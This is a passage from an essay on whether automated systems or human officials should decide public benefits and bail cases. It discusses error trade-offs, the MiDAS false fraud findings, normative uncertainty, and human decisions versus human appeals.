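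An agency's actual goal may be less defensible. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that under MiDAS, the Michigan agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. A manager who cared only about income would have called the system a success. But by Psyche's account, about 85 percent of the system's 40,195 fraud findings were false. The share was somewhat higher in the audit that Crootof and colleagues cite.

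Defenders of machines can reply that the agency could raise the system's threshold for refusal. Suppose it does so until the system wrongly refuses only 100 people, as the officials do. If the system then wrongly pays 450, compared with the officials' 700, it is better no matter how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong payment. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar comparison in their bail study.

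This is a good answer if everyone agrees on what to count. But suppose 80 of the system's 100 wrong refusals fall on people with irregular work, while only 40 of the officials' wrong refusals do. Someone who cares about who bears the errors may still prefer the officials. In bail cases, people may disagree even about which outcome to predict. A model that is good at predicting who will miss court may be poor at predicting who will commit a violent crime.

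An agency can therefore sometimes show that a machine is better without deciding how much each error matters, but it must first decide which errors matter at all. Officials who decide cases themselves also make this choice, each using her own sense of how bad a wrong refusal is, which nobody voted for. The disagreement about values is a good reason for elected representatives to set the goals openly, but it doesn't by itself show that a person has to decide each case.

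### When nobody is sure what is right

Cox argues that setting the goals in advance can be a mistake even when nobody disagrees, because people may be uncertain about what they ought to do, which she calls normative uncertainty. More facts don't necessarily remove it. Even if a driverless car could predict exactly whom it would injure by swerving, its designer might still not know whether it should swerve.

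Cox first uses this against the claim that people should decide because only they can explain themselves. Those who make this claim want explanations that give the reasons that actually produced the decision. Cox imagines a judge hearing a hard case. A runaway driverless car is heading for a crowded junction, and a bystander, Turner, hacks into it and makes it turn. It hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues Turner. Under one legal theory, Turner must pay because she used Primo as a means to save others. Under another, the emergency is a complete defence. Under each theory, the other's answer is obviously wrong, and the judge thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct.

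Cox says it would be rational for the judge to flip a coin. But the judge shouldn't admit this in his opinion, because both theories hold that the case has a clear answer and that a ruling based on a coin flip is wrong. So he gives the legal reasons for whichever side wins and doesn't mention the coin flip. Even an honest, conscientious judge may therefore fail to give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines.

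This weakens the demand for explanation as a general reason to prefer people, especially in hard cases, where explanations seem most important. The point has less force in routine cases. When the benefits official refuses someone because a payslip shows too much income, the reason she gives can easily be her real one. Cox replies that a good explanation in an easy case doesn't reveal what principles the person would follow in a hard one. That is true, but an applicant usually wants to know why the agency refused her, not how the official would decide someone else's case.

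Cox then turns the same uncertainty against the argument from better decisions. Designers who aren't sure which values are right often choose the most plausible ones and build them in. She gives two reasons why this can be irrational, which also apply to benefits:

- An official is 51 percent sure that the rules allow her either to pay or to refuse, and 49 percent sure that they require her to pay. Paying is right on both views. A machine that follows only the likelier view might refuse.
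- An official is 90 percent sure that she should refuse and that paying would be a minor mistake. But she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that refusing would be a grave wrong. If the grave wrong is 50 times as bad as the minor mistake, the expected harm is 5 for refusing and 0.9 for paying. A machine that follows only the likelier view refuses every time.

The second calculation assumes that both kinds of wrong can be measured on the same scale. Cox warns that moral and legal theories may share no such scale, and says that nobody has a general solution.

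She therefore asks how many cases people should settle with a single decision. A driver does well to decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels, because there is no time to think on the road. A court may do better to decide one case at a time, since a new case can show that a principle everyone accepted was wrong. For the benefits office, lawmakers can reasonably set one income limit for everyone, but it is harder to define serious hardship in advance.

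This is a strong objection to systems with one fixed goal, but it isn't always a reason to prefer human decisions. An official with a detailed manual also applies values that someone fixed in advance, and a hundred officials without a manual may treat similar families differently. Cox also describes research on systems that treat people's preferences as uncertain, and so act cautiously and check with them. A benefits system could similarly pay when the law clearly requires it and send doubtful hardship claims to an official.

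Huq excluded moral questions in 2020 partly because machines couldn't handle them. Language models can now write competent moral arguments, and Cox notes that some judges have begun to use these models. She suggests that a model could help judges find conflicts between their own principles. Judges would then have more to consider but would still make the decisions themselves.

### A human decision or a human appeal

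Under a right to a human decision, an official decides before anything happens to the applicant, whereas under a right to a human appeal, the machine can decide first and an official reviews the case only if the applicant objects. An appeal preserves more of the machine's accuracy, because most of its decisions stand without human review.

Reviewing only the refusals that applicants appeal may even improve accuracy where reviewing every refusal helps little. Suppose 100 of the agency's 1,000 daily refusals are wrong, and the official corrects 60 percent of the wrong refusals she reviews but overturns 5 percent of the right ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 60 errors and introduces 45, a net gain of 15. If half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal but only a tenth of the others do, she reviews 140 files, corrects 30 errors and introduces 4 or 5. The net gain is then about 25,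 and she reads about a seventh as many files.

The result depends on who appeals and how persuasive they are. If she wrongly overturns a third of the correct refusals on appeal, the gain disappears. Appeals also leave 70 wrong refusals in place, compared with 40 under full review.

Psyche also warns that letting people appeal individual decisions might widen existing inequalities. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students, partly from past data. Students could not appeal the predicted part of their grades, but if they had been able to, wealthier families would probably have appealed more often. Psyche instead proposes letting people challenge the system as a whole, through compulsory audits or an ombudsman.

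An audit can find a fault that affects thousands of people, but it may miss the one false record that kept Catherine Taylor from getting housing. The agency could allow both audits and individual appeals. It could also reduce wealthier applicants' advantage by making appeals free and offering help with them.

Several arguments for human involvement support a right to appeal to a person better than they support having a person make every decision. An applicant can use an appeal to supply a missing fact, ask for reasons or plead for mercy. For these arguments to hold, the official who hears the appeal must be able to reconsider the case and change the result, not only confirm that the software ran correctly.

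Role-reversibility favours having a human make the initial decision, at least when a court decides guilt, because a defendant convicted by a machine has already been judged by something that could never be in her place. The worry that automation makes state power too easy to use also favours an initial human decision, since a right to appeal doesn't slow the first 10,000 letters. Cox's argument favours one when the case depends on values that nobody has been able to settle in advance.

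If the agency wrongly refuses an applicant and she wins her appeal a month later, it can pay her what she missed, though the money may come too late to save her flat. A defendant wrongly jailed for a month before trial can't get that time back. The case for a human decision before the machine's result takes effect is therefore stronger for jail than for most benefits, provided that the judge has the time and information to decide for herself.
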